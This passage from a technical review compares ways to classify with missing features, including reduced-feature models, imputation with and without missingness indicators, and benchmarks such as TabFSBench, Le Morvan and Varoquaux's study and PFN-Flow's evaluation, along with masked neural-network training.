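Papež and colleagues compared the circuit with four neural networks for nested data on eight data sets. On complete inputs, the circuit's average rank was 2.4 out of five, behind two networks that tied at 1.6. When the researchers removed values at random from the test data, the circuit did as well as the networks or better, and on two data sets, Cora and WebKP, it kept its accuracy noticeably longer as the number of missing values grew.

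The advantage was modest for a model that can marginalise exactly, possibly because Papež and colleagues trained the circuits for classification. Peharz and colleagues found on MNIST that such training can leave a circuit with a poor model of the features.

### A separate model for each set of features

Training a new classifier on only the features that are present avoids both marginalisation and imputation. If a patient arrives without a blood test, the hospital deletes the blood-test column from its training data and fits a model to the rest. This model estimates P(y | o) directly, so it needs no distribution for the missing features. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost call it a reduced-feature model and found in 2007 that researchers hardly ever used it.

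"Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models" (Saar-Tsechansky and Provost, 2007) compares three methods on 15 data sets with complete training data. The features in the top two levels of a decision tree were removed from the test cases. Reduced-feature models are trained using only the features that a test case still has. Predictive imputation estimates missing categories with a decision tree and missing numbers with linear regression. C4.5's method sends fractions of a case down each branch when the feature tested there is missing. Compared with having every feature, accuracy fell by an average of 3.8% with reduced-feature models, 8.7% with predictive imputation and 13.0% with C4.5's method. These are relative changes, so a fall of 10% takes an accuracy of 80% to 72%.

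Each alternative to the reduced-feature model performed badly on some data sets. On Credit, predictive imputation was 23% worse than the reduced-feature model. On Priceline, a set of web-browsing records, C4.5's method was 35% worse, while predictive imputation was within half a percent of the reduced-feature model.

Saar-Tsechansky and Provost explain this pattern by how well the other features predict the missing one. Predictive imputation works well when they predict it accurately, whereas C4.5's method tends to work better when they don't, which is surprising for a method that averages over the possible values. Their example has two features, A and B, that both always equal the class. A decision tree needs only one of them, so it splits on A and ignores B. If A is then missing, C4.5 follows both branches and can only guess the class, even though it could be read from B.

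C4.5 does not use the value of B when it sets its weights. A generative forest would classify this example correctly, because the value of B matches the training cases at only one of the two leaves.

The reduced-feature models were also more accurate with other types of classifier. With ensembles of 30 trees, they beat predictive imputation on 12 of the 15 data sets and C4.5's method on 14. With logistic regression, they beat predictive imputation on all 15, but by only 2.6% on average. The smaller gap is consistent with the theory that filling in a good estimate causes little loss of accuracy when the classifier is nearly linear.

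Saar-Tsechansky and Provost removed the most important features to make the differences between methods visible, which probably exaggerates them. When they removed features at random instead, reduced-feature models still lost accuracy more slowly than imputation as more features went missing. They also tested four business data sets in which values were naturally missing from both the training and test data. Reduced-feature models were the most accurate on all four, but only by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points.

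These results do not show that separate models are better than marginalising in a good joint model, because neither method they were compared with computes the expected prediction properly. Predictive imputation uses only one completion, and C4.5's method uses poor weights. Correia and colleagues marginalised in a joint model but did not include separate models in their comparison. Separate models do have one clear advantage, since each uses fewer features with the same number of training cases and does not need an estimate of the feature distribution, which could be wrong.

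### What separate models cost

A table with *N* features needs 2^N − 1 models to cover every combination of missing features. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost needed more than half an hour to train all 256 models for a housing data set with eight features, or about seven seconds per model. At that speed, training the models for a table with 20 features would take almost three months. They judged storing the models impractical once more than about a dozen features can be missing at the same time.

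One way round this is to train a model only when a case with a new set of gaps arrives. That avoids storing the models, but the user has to keep the training data and wait for each new model. Another is to store models for some sets of gaps and use imputation for the rest. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost rank the sets by

(probability of this set of gaps) × (estimated accuracy of its own model − estimated accuracy with imputation).

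On the housing data, storing even a few models this way improved accuracy considerably. Picking the highest-ranked sets of missing features isn't necessarily optimal, because a model trained for one set can also work for others. For example, a model that uses neither age nor income still works when only income is missing.

Their third solution trains one model per feature, each without that feature. If three features are missing, the classifier averages the three corresponding models, each of which uses C4.5's method for the other two missing features. The housing data needs eight models, which took about a minute to train. The table shows the average gain in accuracy over a single tree with predictive imputation when three features were missing.

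| Method | Small ensemble | 30 models per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of trees with imputation | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| One model per missing feature | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Separate model for each set of features | 5.3% (single tree) | 8.1% |

In the first column, the version that uses fewer resources gets a little over half of the benefit of full separate models, and some of that comes from averaging several trees. Its advantage over an ordinary ensemble shrinks as more features go missing, because each of its models then has to fill in more missing values.

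### Removing the same columns from every case

The largest comparison, *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), tested 24 models on 12 data sets. Four of the data sets have two classes, four have three or more, and four require predicting a number. They range from 150 irises with four features to 84,000 cases with 54 features. The models learn from complete data and are then tested with whole columns missing, as when a sensor fails permanently.

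Cheng and colleagues removed the columns in four ways:

- one column at a time
- cumulatively, starting with the column least correlated with the target
- cumulatively, starting with the most correlated column
- at random, averaging over up to 10,000 combinations for each number of columns removed

Every model received the training mean in place of a missing numeric column and the most common value in place of a missing categorical one, so a removed column is constant across the test set.

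The next table gives the average relative change in accuracy on the four two-class data sets. LightGBM and CatBoost are gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. TabPFN is a Transformer trained in advance to classify rows in small tables. TabLLM is a language model that reads each row as text, including the column names.

| Model | 20% of columns removed | 40% | 60% | 80% |
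|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | −0.065 | −0.192 | −0.249 | −0.310 |
| CatBoost | −0.035 | −0.105 | −0.155 | −0.238 |
| TabPFN | −0.048 | −0.118 | −0.165 | −0.235 |
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.024 | −0.062 | −0.107 | −0.185 |
| TabLLM | −0.022 | −0.042 | −0.056 | −0.066 |

A relative change of −0.310 would reduce a model's accuracy from 85% to 59%. The boosted trees lost more accuracy than the perceptron, probably because a mean value sends every case down the same branch of a split, whereas a smoother model's output changes less in response to one unusual value.

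Relative change makes models that were poor to begin with look better. On the credit-risk data with every column present, TabLLM scored 63.0% and the perceptron 69.3%, while LightGBM scored 75.7% and so had more accuracy to lose. Several other networks scored exactly 69.5% whichever column was missing, which is what a model would score by classifying every customer as a good risk.

A small loss of accuracy may only reflect a low starting point, so it helps to rank the models by accuracy as well. On complete two-class data, CatBoost came second of 24, LightGBM fifth, TabLLM ninth and the perceptron thirteenth. With 80% of the columns removed, TabLLM rose to first and the perceptron to eighth, while CatBoost fell to fifth and LightGBM to twenty-second. TabLLM's robustness on these data sets is therefore not due only to a low starting point. By contrast, a network called NODE lost only 11% of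 its accuracy with 80% of the columns removed, but it started twenty-second and rose only to fourteenth.

TabLLM did not keep its advantage on harder tasks. When 80% of the columns were removed from the data sets with three or more classes, it lost 31% of its accuracy, while the perceptron lost 20% and LightGBM lost 40%.

TabLLM did even worse on Nomao, an additional data set with 118 features, where the task is to decide whether two business listings refer to the same place. With 80% of the columns removed, its accuracy fell from 95.9% to 50.6%, well below the roughly 71% achieved by always choosing the larger class. The perceptron's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 87.4%, and LightGBM's only from 97.0% to 95.4%. Many of Nomao's columns measure similarity between the same names and addresses, so the remaining columns could plausibly make up for those removed.

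LightGBM's reported accuracy on Nomao is 89.0% with 100% of the columns removed, but no classifier could beat 71% if every column held a constant. On Madelon, an artificial data set with two equally common classes, CatBoost's reported accuracy is 84.1% with all 500 columns removed. Either some columns remained or the figures contain errors, so the apparent robustness of trees on these two data sets needs confirmation.

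### Does mean imputation treat trees unfairly?

Boosted trees can handle missing values without imputation, so filling the gaps with means could understate how well they perform. XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, learns a default branch for missing values at each split. Tajabadi and Heider describe how it tries sending the training cases with gaps down each branch and keeps the better one.

Cheng and colleagues found that tree models' built-in handling of missing values usually did slightly worse than mean imputation. With 80% of the columns removed, XGBoost scored 57.7% with its own method and 62.8% with mean imputation, while CatBoost scored 63.7% and 64.3%. This is probably because the training data had no missing values. XGBoost could not learn a default branch, so it sent every missing value to the left, and CatBoost treated missing values as lower than any observed one. Mean imputation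 therefore did not hold the trees back here, but it might have if their training data had contained missing values.

This check probably covers only one data set. Its accuracies for CatBoost and TabPFN with mean imputation are identical to those Cheng and colleagues report elsewhere for a table with 11 columns, the same number as in their heart-disease data. In the same check, with 80% of the columns removed, the perceptron scored 72.3% when means replaced the missing values and 57.2% when zeros did. The choice of substitute mattered much less for the trees.

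These results use the first version of TabPFN, from 2023, which handles only classification and up to 100 features. Version 2 appears only on the benchmark's online leaderboard. TabPFN takes the labelled training cases as input each time it makes a prediction, and needs no further training. A user could therefore delete the missing columns from the training cases as well, and get the equivalent of a separate model for each set of features with little extra computation. The benchmark instead filled the missing columns with substitute values, as it did for every other model.

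Cheng and colleagues trained models directly on the reduced tables to estimate the best accuracy possible without the missing columns. These models consistently did better than models trained on the full tables and given substitutes for the missing values. This agrees with Saar-Tsechansky and Provost's result and means that part of the loss in the table above was avoidable.

### How much the choice of column matters

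Removing one column from the 11-column table usually changed CatBoost's accuracy, initially 87.9%, by a point or two. Removing the column most correlated with the diagnosis reduced it to 66.3%. Removing seven or eight columns at random had about the same effect, reducing accuracy to 68.2% and 64.3% respectively. A missing rate of 9% can therefore reduce accuracy as much as one of 70%, depending on which column is missing. TabPFN's accuracy fell only from 86.2% to 81.7% without the most correlated column, so much of CatBoost's loss came from its response to the substitute value.

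To describe this effect across all 12 data sets, Cheng and colleagues summed the correlations between the removed columns and the target and compared the total with the relative loss of performance. The relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of 0.74, so the total accounts for about 55% of the variation in the loss (0.74 squared).

Part of that link arises because removing more columns raises the total and also tends to lower accuracy, so a simple count of removed columns would correlate with the loss too. The single-column experiments are better evidence that importance itself matters, because the number of removed columns stays fixed. Across the data sets, removing a column that was more strongly correlated with the target generally lowered accuracy more.

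Removing the least correlated columns often made no difference to accuracy, and removing some of them improved it, which suggests that the models had been using those columns poorly.

Adding up correlations also ignores redundancy, since two identical columns each count in full towards the total. A column can be uncorrelated with the class on its own and still be essential in combination with another. The total is therefore a rough guide to which sensors or tests are worth protecting. Removing a column, retraining the classifier and measuring its accuracy is a more direct way to find out how much that column matters.

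## Imputation when the training data also have gaps

A hospital that lacks blood tests for some new patients probably lacks them for many past patients too. It can fill the gaps in both sets of records by the same rule and train its classifier on the result. In most of the table experiments above, the classifiers were trained on complete data and given filled-in values only at test time. A classifier trained on filled-in values can learn what they stand for, so how well the gaps are filled matters much less.

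### Why a constant can be enough

Suppose the hospital has records of 200 patients with the same age and fever, and half of them, at random, have no marker result. Among the 100 with a result, infection rates are as before: 27 of the 30 with a high marker and 14 of the 70 with a low one. Among the 100 without a result, 41 had an infection. The hospital codes low as 0, high as 1 and missing as the mean, 0.3. Only patients without a result have the value 0.3, so a decision tree can separate them by splitting at 0.15 and 0.5, and output the correct 41% for them.

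Filling in the most common value, "low", does not work here. The low group then contains 170 patients, 55 of whom had an infection, so the tree outputs 32% for all of them. That is too high for patients who tested low (20%) and too low for untested patients (41%).

Josse and colleagues proved a general version of this for numerical features. If the same constant fills the gaps in training and at test, the predictions approach the best possible ones as the training data grow. They assume that the gaps depend only on features that are always observed, and that the learner is universally consistent, meaning that with enough data it approaches the best predictor for any data distribution. Nearest-neighbour methods and some decision trees have this property. The choice of constant makes no difference with unlimited data, because a continuous measurement almost never equals it exactly. For categorical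 features, they recommend adding a "missing" category.

The constant has to be the same in the training and test cases. If an analyst fills gaps in the test cases with the test mean instead of the training mean, the value that marks a gap changes, and what the model learned about missing values may no longer apply. The proof also assumes that the training and test cases, including their gaps, come from the same distribution.

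*Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for this kind of result when only one feature can be missing. It argues for simple fills partly because multiple imputation may require training several models and running each on several completions of every new case.

Le Morvan and colleagues extended the theorem to almost every smooth imputation rule, any number of missing features and every missingness mechanism, including MNAR. The theorem is about predicting a number, but they note that the same argument covers two-class classification, where the number is the probability of one class.

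The proof is geometric. With three features, complete cases spread through three-dimensional space. If one feature is missing, the imputed value depends only on the two observed values, so all cases with that mask lie on a surface. Cases with two features missing lie on a curve, and cases with all three missing share a single point. Two such surfaces normally cross only along a line, where practically no cases fall. A flexible learner can therefore infer from the completed vector which features were missing and fit the best prediction for each mask separately.

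With a few imputation rules, the learner can't distinguish cases that are missing different features. If there are two features, for example, copying the observed value into the missing one puts all incomplete cases on the same diagonal line, whichever feature was missing.

The learner can normally recover the mask, so it approaches P(y | o, m), the optimal prediction given the observed values o and the mask m. Marginalising a joint model of only the features and the class gives P(y | o), which is worse when the pattern of gaps carries information about the class. With unlimited data, imputing and then learning can therefore beat marginalisation, even if the imputation is crude.

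### What happens with limited data

Real training sets are far from that limit. With 50 features, each missing independently with probability one half, there are about 10^15 equally likely masks. A training set of 100,000 cases almost certainly has no repeated masks, so the learner can't fit each mask separately and has to generalise between them.

The function the model has to learn can also be discontinuous, and a neural network, which computes a continuous function, can only approximate it. In the earlier example from Josse and colleagues, the outcome is x² plus noise and *x* is uniform between 0 and 1. When the gaps are filled with the mean, 0.5, the best prediction at exactly 0.5 is 1/3, because *x* is missing in nearly all the cases there. At 0.49 and 0.51, the best predictions are still 0.24 and 0.26.

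More accurate fills don't remove the problem. Le Morvan and colleagues proved that, if some cases are complete, no continuous function is optimal on data filled with conditional means, unless the best predictor for complete data is also optimal on the filled data. One can instead choose the fill to suit the predictor. In the example, filling in 0.577 removes the jump, because 0.577² is about 1/3. But with several features, that fill may have to jump as the observed values change.

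These jumps may matter little in practice. Le Morvan and colleagues simulated 50 Gaussian features with half the values missing, and trained on 100,000 cases. A multilayer perceptron trained on data filled in with the true conditional means came close to the best possible predictions for all three curved functions they tried. Simpler fills made the learning problem harder, so the choice of fill still mattered even with 100,000 cases.

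The theorem doesn't apply to learners with limited flexibility. Even if the outcome is a linear function of the features, the best predictor after constant imputation generally has a different linear formula for each mask. A single linear regression can't represent all of these formulas, however much training data it has.

### A benchmark of 26 pipelines

*Imputation for Prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) tested how much imputation accuracy affects prediction accuracy on 19 real data sets. Each task was to predict a number, such as a house price, using between 3 and 79 numerical features. The training sets ranged from about 3,000 to 50,000 cases. Le Morvan and Varoquaux deleted 20% or 50% of the values completely at random in both the training and test data, and fitted every imputer on the training data only.

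They used four imputers:

- the mean of each feature
- an iterative linear method similar to MICE
- missForest
- the conditional mean under a Gaussian distribution fitted to the observed values

Each imputer's output went to three predictors: a multilayer perceptron, XGBoost and SAINT (a Transformer for tabular data). Running every combination with and without missingness indicators gave 24 pipelines. XGBoost and SAINT can also take incomplete inputs directly, which added two more. The experiments used 10 random splits of each data set and a hyperparameter search for two of the predictors, and took 325 days of processor time.

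Le Morvan and Varoquaux scored both imputation and prediction by R², which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for always giving the average. The imputation scores of the best and worst imputers differed by an average of 0.5 when 20% of values were missing and 0.3 when 50% were missing. For each predictor and data set, they fitted a line to 40 pairs of imputation and prediction scores, from four imputers and ten splits. The slope estimates how much prediction improves when imputation does.

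Most slopes were positive, so better imputation did tend to go with better prediction, but they rarely exceeded 0.1. A gain of 0.1 in imputation R² therefore brought a gain of at most about 0.01 in prediction. For XGBoost, the strongest predictor, the average slope was about 0.025 or less. At a missing rate of 50%, replacing the worst imputer with the best would then add

0.3 × 0.025 = 0.0075

to its prediction R². Differences between data sets were usually larger than that. XGBoost with missForest and indicators, one of the strongest pipelines overall, came first on only 4 of the 19.

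The perceptron gained the most from better fills and was the only predictor whose gain was statistically significant without indicators. This fits the theory, since a more flexible learner can make up for a crude fill. Slopes were somewhat larger at 50% missing than at 20%, but still very small for the strong predictors.

When Le Morvan and Varoquaux repeated the experiments with an artificial outcome that was a linear function of the features, the correlation between imputation accuracy and prediction accuracy was higher by 0.1 to 0.3 on average, depending on the predictor. Better imputation improves prediction more reliably in this case because the best prediction is the linear formula applied to the conditional means.

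Imputation R² does not fully measure how useful the imputed values are for training a predictor. With 50% of values missing, missForest and the iterative linear method imputed about equally accurately, but predictors trained on missForest's values tended to do better. The Gaussian method was the most accurate at that rate and ran about a hundred times faster than missForest.

### Why an indicator helps when gaps are random

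Adding missingness indicators generally improved predictions in this benchmark and made the choice of imputer matter less. On a bicycle rental data set with half the values missing, the perceptron's slope was 0.23 without indicators and −0.01 with them. The benefit is surprising at first, because when values are missing completely at random, a gap gives no information about the outcome.

The x² example shows how such an indicator can still help. Write *m* = 1 if *x* is missing and *m* = 0 if it is observed, and fill in the mean as before. The best prediction is then

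x² + m/12,

which equals 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 for a missing value. The jump at 0.5 has gone, and the learner only has to add a constant when *m* is 1. The average outcome is 1/3 whether or not *x* is missing, so *m* is useless by itself. It is useful because it shows whether 0.5 is a measurement or a guess.

Adding *m* would not improve a linear model here. The straight line that best fits x² between 0 and 1 is x − 1/6, which already gives 1/3 at 0.5. Le Morvan and Varoquaux cite a proof by Mike Van Ness and colleagues that the best linear predictor gives indicators zero weight when values are missing completely at random.

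Missingness indicators might help only because extra random inputs can guard against overfitting, or because the predictor needs to know how many values are missing. Le Morvan and Varoquaux tested this by shuffling the indicators within each case, which preserves the number of missing values but not which features they belong to. Shuffled indicators made the perceptron and SAINT worse and left XGBoost unchanged, whereas the true indicators improved predictions. The predictors were therefore using the identity of the missing features. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that they used it to represent jumps, but this remains a hypothesis.

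XGBoost's results fit the idea that predictors need to distinguish imputed values from measured ones. With half the values missing and no indicators, no imputer improved on XGBoost's built-in handling of gaps. Values filled in by missForest look like measurements, which hides the gaps. When indicators marked the gaps, XGBoost did benefit from missForest. In a separate check, an important feature mattered about half as much to XGBoost's predictions, on average, when its value was imputed as when it was observed.

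Indicators double the number of inputs but require little computation compared with an elaborate imputer. Le Morvan and Varoquaux also cite a benchmark of automated machine learning by George Paterakis and colleagues, in which no method did significantly better than filling in the mean or the most common value and adding indicators.

### When high values go missing more often

Deleting values at random is the most favourable case for imputation, because the observed values are then representative of the missing ones. Le Morvan and Varoquaux therefore reran all their experiments with self-censoring, a kind of MNAR in which the chance that a value goes missing depends on the value itself. This chance rose with the value, following a cumulative normal curve. At an overall missing rate of 50%, a value two standard deviations above the mean went missing about 84% of the time, compared with about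 16% for a value two standard deviations below it.

With these settings, the missing values of a Gaussian feature are on average about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the observed ones. Even a sophisticated imputer trained on the observed values will therefore tend to underestimate the missing ones.

The slopes were consistently smaller than with random gaps. Without indicators, better imputation made the predictions of XGBoost and SAINT slightly worse on average. The likely reason is that, with mean imputation, a predictor can learn that a value exactly at the mean was probably missing, and therefore probably high, whereas more realistic imputed values hide which values were missing. These results come from one self-censoring rule of moderate strength, and other rules could give larger or smaller effects.

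### Evidence from classification

All 19 tasks in that benchmark were regression. Shadbahr, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of imputation quality on machine learning classifiers*, studied binary classification. They used two simulated data sets and three clinical ones, in which the class was whether a patient survived. The largest clinical set, MIMIC-III, covers 7,214 intensive-care patients and 14 features. The other two clinical sets, on breast cancer and COVID-19, already had gaps. In MIMIC-III and the simulated sets, Shadbahr and colleagues deleted 25% or 50% of the values at random, choosing the rate separately for the training and test data.

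They combined five imputers with five classifiers, ranging from logistic regression to neural networks. The imputers were mean imputation, MICE, missForest, the generative adversarial network GAIN and the variational autoencoder MIWAE. They scored each combination by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

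An analysis of variance showed that the missing rate in the test data affected AUC most, and the rate in the training data mattered far less. The choice of imputer had a small effect and made only a marginal difference on the clinical data, although mean imputation came last on MIMIC-III at every missing rate. On the breast cancer data, only the choice of classifier had a significant effect. The relative size of these effects depends on the options compared, so a wider range of missing rates or a worse imputer could have changed it.

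Part of the explanation may be that the usual error measures are poor guides to imputation quality. Random draws from the correct distribution have twice the mean squared error of the conditional mean, yet only the draws reproduce how the missing values vary. MICE likewise had the largest errors on individual values but generally came closest to the true distribution. Shadbahr and colleagues recommend judging imputers by how closely they match that distribution. On MIMIC-III, a closer match did go with a higher AUC, while errors on individual values hardly mattered. But the pattern was reversed on one of the simulated sets, so the evidence for this advice is thin.

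Poor imputation can also do harm that AUC doesn't show. Shadbahr and colleagues compared accurate classifiers trained on well and badly imputed versions of a simulated data set in which all 25 features were equally important. They expected each feature's contributions to the predictions to be symmetric. For a random forest, 21 of the 25 features were closer to symmetric after MICE than after mean imputation. For XGBoost, only 15 of the 25 were closer after MICE than after GAIN, which could easily be chance. Someone who uses a classifier to learn which symptoms matter therefore has more reason to care about imputation quality than someone who only wants predictions.

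Salvador and colleagues ran a larger test on 98 classification data sets, with missing rates from 10% to 80% and six missingness mechanisms. The classifier was a small neural network without indicators. They tested standard imputers, TabImpute (a Transformer trained in advance to fill in tables), and their own method, which adjusts a standard fill while the classifier trains to reduce classification errors. The table gives each method's recovery ratio, which is its accuracy divided by the accuracy on complete data.

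| Imputer | Gaps in training only | Same gaps in training and test | Different missing rates | Different mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.958 | 0.890 | 0.704 | 0.718 |
| Median | 0.957 | 0.886 | 0.705 | 0.716 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.960 | 0.888 | 0.704 | 0.722 |
| missForest | 0.958 | 0.859 | 0.692 | 0.702 |
| TabImpute | 0.958 | 0.879 | 0.691 | 0.707 |
| Adjusted with the classifier | 0.964 | 0.893 | 0.818 | 0.838 |

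When the training and test gaps matched, filling them with the mean worked better than missForest and about as well as the method trained with the classifier. Methods that filled in numerical values more accurately tended to lead to better classification, but the rank correlation was only 0.32, and it was 0.16 with gaps in the training data alone.

The first two columns use the same data sets, mechanisms and rates. Gaps in the training data alone reduce accuracy by about 4%, and gaps in both the training and test data reduce it by 11% to 14%. Most of the loss therefore comes from information missing at test time, which agrees with Shadbahr and colleagues.

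### Why test-time deletion gives a different answer

The choice of fill made a large difference when features were deleted only at test time. The earlier example with 100 weak features shows why this is compatible with these benchmarks. In that example, a classifier trained on complete data predicted class 0 almost every time when half the features were replaced with zeros.

A classifier trained on data with the same gaps, also filled with zeros, can learn to predict class 1 when a case has at least 25 ones. Each of the 50 observed features is 1 in 60% of class 1 cases and 40% of class 0 cases, so class 1 averages 30 ones and class 0 averages 20. The classifier's accuracy is then 88%, although the fill is as bad as before. The best possible accuracy is 92%. The classifier loses the other four percentage points because a zero can be either a measurement or a gap, and an indicator of which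 features are missing would recover them.

The classifier has learned a rule specific to that missing rate. If 80% of the features are missing at test time, class 1 averages only 12 ones, and the classifier again nearly always predicts class 0. The best possible accuracy at that rate is 81%.

This may explain the low ratios in the last two columns of the table, where Salvador and colleagues changed the missing rate or the mechanism between training and test. These columns cover only 36 of the data sets, chosen to exclude those with very unequal classes, so part of the drop may come from the choice of data.

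The method trained with the classifier held up much better under these changes, but not always. With 30% of values missing in training and 70% at test, its accuracy was 11 percentage points higher than that of the best standard imputer. With 10% missing in training and 30% at test, it was 1.5 points lower. The method also hides up to 20% of the observed values during training, which the standard pipelines don't do. Some of its advantage may come from training on these extra gaps rather than from better imputed values.

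Accurate imputation should help more when the classifier has been trained only on complete records. In the *IMAGIC-500* benchmark, Sun, Selby and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest on complete records from a synthetic population of 500,000 people to predict each person's level of education. They then deleted 10% to 50% of the test values and filled them in with 14 different methods. The classifier lost the least AUC with the methods that filled in the values most accurately. One of the features was years of schooling, so accurate imputation of that feature alone may have made a large difference.

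None of these benchmarks includes a joint model that marginalises over the missing features. GAIN and MIWAE are generative models, but Shadbahr and colleagues used them only to fill in values for a separate classifier. They did, however, run each classifier on several imputed versions of the data and pool the outputs, which resembles an expected prediction. The benchmarks show that better imputation adds little once the predictor has trained with gaps, but they don't test whether a good joint model would do better. Skryagin and colleagues came nearest to this comparison by training a circuit and a neural network on digits with missing pixels, but their network had no indicator to distinguish a missing pixel from a black one.

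## Neural networks trained to predict from partial inputs

A classifier trained on imputed data has to learn to distinguish real values from imputed ones. A more direct method is to train a neural network to predict the class from only the observed values and the mask. If the training data are complete, one can create gaps by hiding different features each time a case is used in training. This method requires neither an imputer nor a separate model of the features.

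### Why masked training approximates marginalisation

Suppose the hospital trains a network with the usual cross-entropy loss on many 60-year-olds with a fever and no marker result, of whom 41% have an infection. If the network outputs a probability *q* of infection for them, its average loss is

−0.41 × log q − 0.59 × log(1 − q).

The loss is 0.792 when *q* is 20% and is lowest, at 0.677, when *q* is 41%. Training therefore pushes the output towards the number that marginalisation gives, although the network never estimates how common high markers are.

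The same argument works for any partial input. Let P be the true class probabilities given the observed values *o* and the mask *m*, and let Q be the network's output. The average loss is

−Σ P(y | o, m) × log Q(y | o, m) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q), with the sum over every class y.

The first term, the entropy of P, measures how uncertain the class is given the partial input, and the network can't change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far Q is from P. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the network outputs P(y | o, m), the optimal prediction. If an experimenter hides features at random, P(y | o, m) equals P(y | o), the result of marginalising the true joint distribution.

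A real network only approximates this, because its size, training data and optimiser are limited. The approximation also depends on which masks occur in training, because training minimises the average loss over masks, weighted by how often each mask occurs. A mask that never occurs does not affect the loss, so the network's predictions for it depend entirely on how the network generalises from other masks.

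*Marformer* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every training case reveals either feature 1 or feature 2, but never both. No amount of such data can show whether one feature predicts the other, yet a network will still output a prediction of feature 2 from feature 1, possibly with high confidence.

### Earlier designs

In *Processing of missing data by neural networks* (2018), Marek Śmieja and colleagues built part of the averaging into the network by changing only its first layer. They modelled the features with a mixture of Gaussians, whose parameters the network learns along with its weights. When features are missing, each first-layer unit outputs its average activation over the missing features' possible values, instead of its activation for one imputed value.

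The ReLU, a common unit, computes a weighted sum of the features and replaces negative results with zero. If the missing features make this sum Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, filling in their means gives an activation of 0. But the average activation is 0.80, because negative sums become zero and so don't cancel the positive ones. A short formula gives this average exactly, so the layer can compute it without sampling.

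Śmieja and colleagues proved that two different input distributions can't produce the same average activation for every choice of weights. A wide enough first layer therefore keeps information about which values are plausible. But the later layers receive only averages, so the output is generally not the expected prediction. Suppose a first-layer unit outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next unit subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero. The correct average output is 0.5, but passing on the average activation of 1 gives 0.

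Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2020), in *NeuMiss networks*, started from a case where they could write down the optimal prediction. If the features are Gaussian, the outcome is a linear function of them, and the gaps are MCAR or MAR, the best prediction fills in conditional means. Computing those means requires inverting the covariance matrix of the observed features, which is a different matrix for every mask. Their network approximates the inverse by repeating

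new estimate = (I − Σ) × old estimate + I,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the observed features and I is the identity matrix. With a single observed feature of variance 0.5, the correct inverse is 2. Starting from 1, the estimates are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, so each step halves the error.

Each step becomes one layer of the network. The layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then by the mask, which sets the entries for missing features to zero. The masking replaces the usual ReLU and lets the network use the same weights for every mask. Le Morvan and colleagues estimate that the number of training cases needed grows with the square of the number of features. The number needed to fit each mask separately doubles with each added feature. For 20 features, ignoring constants, these are 400 cases and about a million.

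The error of the approximation provably shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, at a rate that depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. When features nearly duplicate one another, this eigenvalue is close to zero and the guarantee is weak, although the network learns each layer's weights freely and may do better than the fixed formula. These results concern predicting a number, not a class.

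The third design, supMIWAE, averages predictions over sampled completions. It extends *MIWAE* (2018), a variational autoencoder trained on incomplete data. *Probabilistic Imputation for Time-series Classification with Missing Data* (2023) describes supMIWAE as a joint model of the observed input, the mask and the class. An encoder proposes several codes from the observed values, a decoder turns each code into a completion, and a classifier predicts the class for each completion. The average gives more weight to codes that the encoder proposes too rarely.

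Suppose the encoder proposes a high marker for the feverish patient in half the draws, when the correct share is 30%. Each high draw then gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and each low draw a weight of 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. The weighted average is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.41,

which is the expected prediction. *MIWAE* shows that such averages converge to the right answer under its model as the number of draws grows. With few draws they can be noisy, and every draw needs another pass through the decoder and the classifier.

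### Pretraining on simulated incomplete tables

Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness*, apply masked training to whole tables. Their model, PFN-Flow, is a transformer that reads the labelled cases along with each new one, as TabPFN does. It learned to classify from simulated tables of 1,152 cases, each produced in four steps:

1. Draw a random set of cause-and-effect relations between variables.
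2. Generate complete cases from them, with up to 100 features and between two and ten classes.
3. Score every cell with a random network, and delete the lowest-scoring cells of each feature. The share to delete is drawn separately for each feature, from between 0 and 30% at the start of training and between 0 and 80% later on.
4. Hide the classes of the last 5% of cases, and train the transformer to predict them.

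The scores depend on the simulated data, so a value's size can affect whether it goes missing. One missing value can also cause another, as when someone who skips the question "Do you smoke?" also leaves the number of cigarettes blank. Liang and colleagues call missing values linked in this way structural missingness.

By the cross-entropy argument, training pushes the output towards the class probabilities averaged over the missing values in both the labelled cases and the new one. The transformer classifies without drawing values for the missing entries. A second part of the model can draw them for users who want an imputed table. Liang and colleagues prove that a network with the lowest possible loss gives the exact probabilities for tables from the simulation, provided the architecture can represent them. For a real table, the quality of the answer depends on how well the simulation covers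 tables like it.

They tested PFN-Flow on 43 public classification datasets with naturally missing values in both the labelled and the test cases. They compared it with 48 combinations of four classifiers (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and TabPFN) and 12 treatments of missing values, which were 11 imputers, such as missForest, and leaving the gaps for the classifier to handle. The table gives the average AUC. TDM and MOT-LIN are the imputers in the best competing combination for each group.

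| Method | 33 tables with up to 10% missing | 10 tables with more than 10% missing |
|---|---|---|
| PFN-Flow | 0.8694 | 0.8172 |
| PFN-Flow, pretrained without linked gaps | 0.8663 | 0.8065 |
| CatBoost with TDM | 0.8664 | 0.7970 |
| XGBoost with MOT-LIN | 0.8611 | 0.8111 |
| XGBoost, no imputation | 0.8634 | 0.8047 |
| TabPFN, no imputation | 0.8545 | 0.7985 |

PFN-Flow had the highest average in both groups, but it led the best competitor by only 0.003 and 0.006. Its average rank among the 50 methods was 16.8 in the first group and 11.4 in the second, so at least ten other methods scored higher on a typical table.

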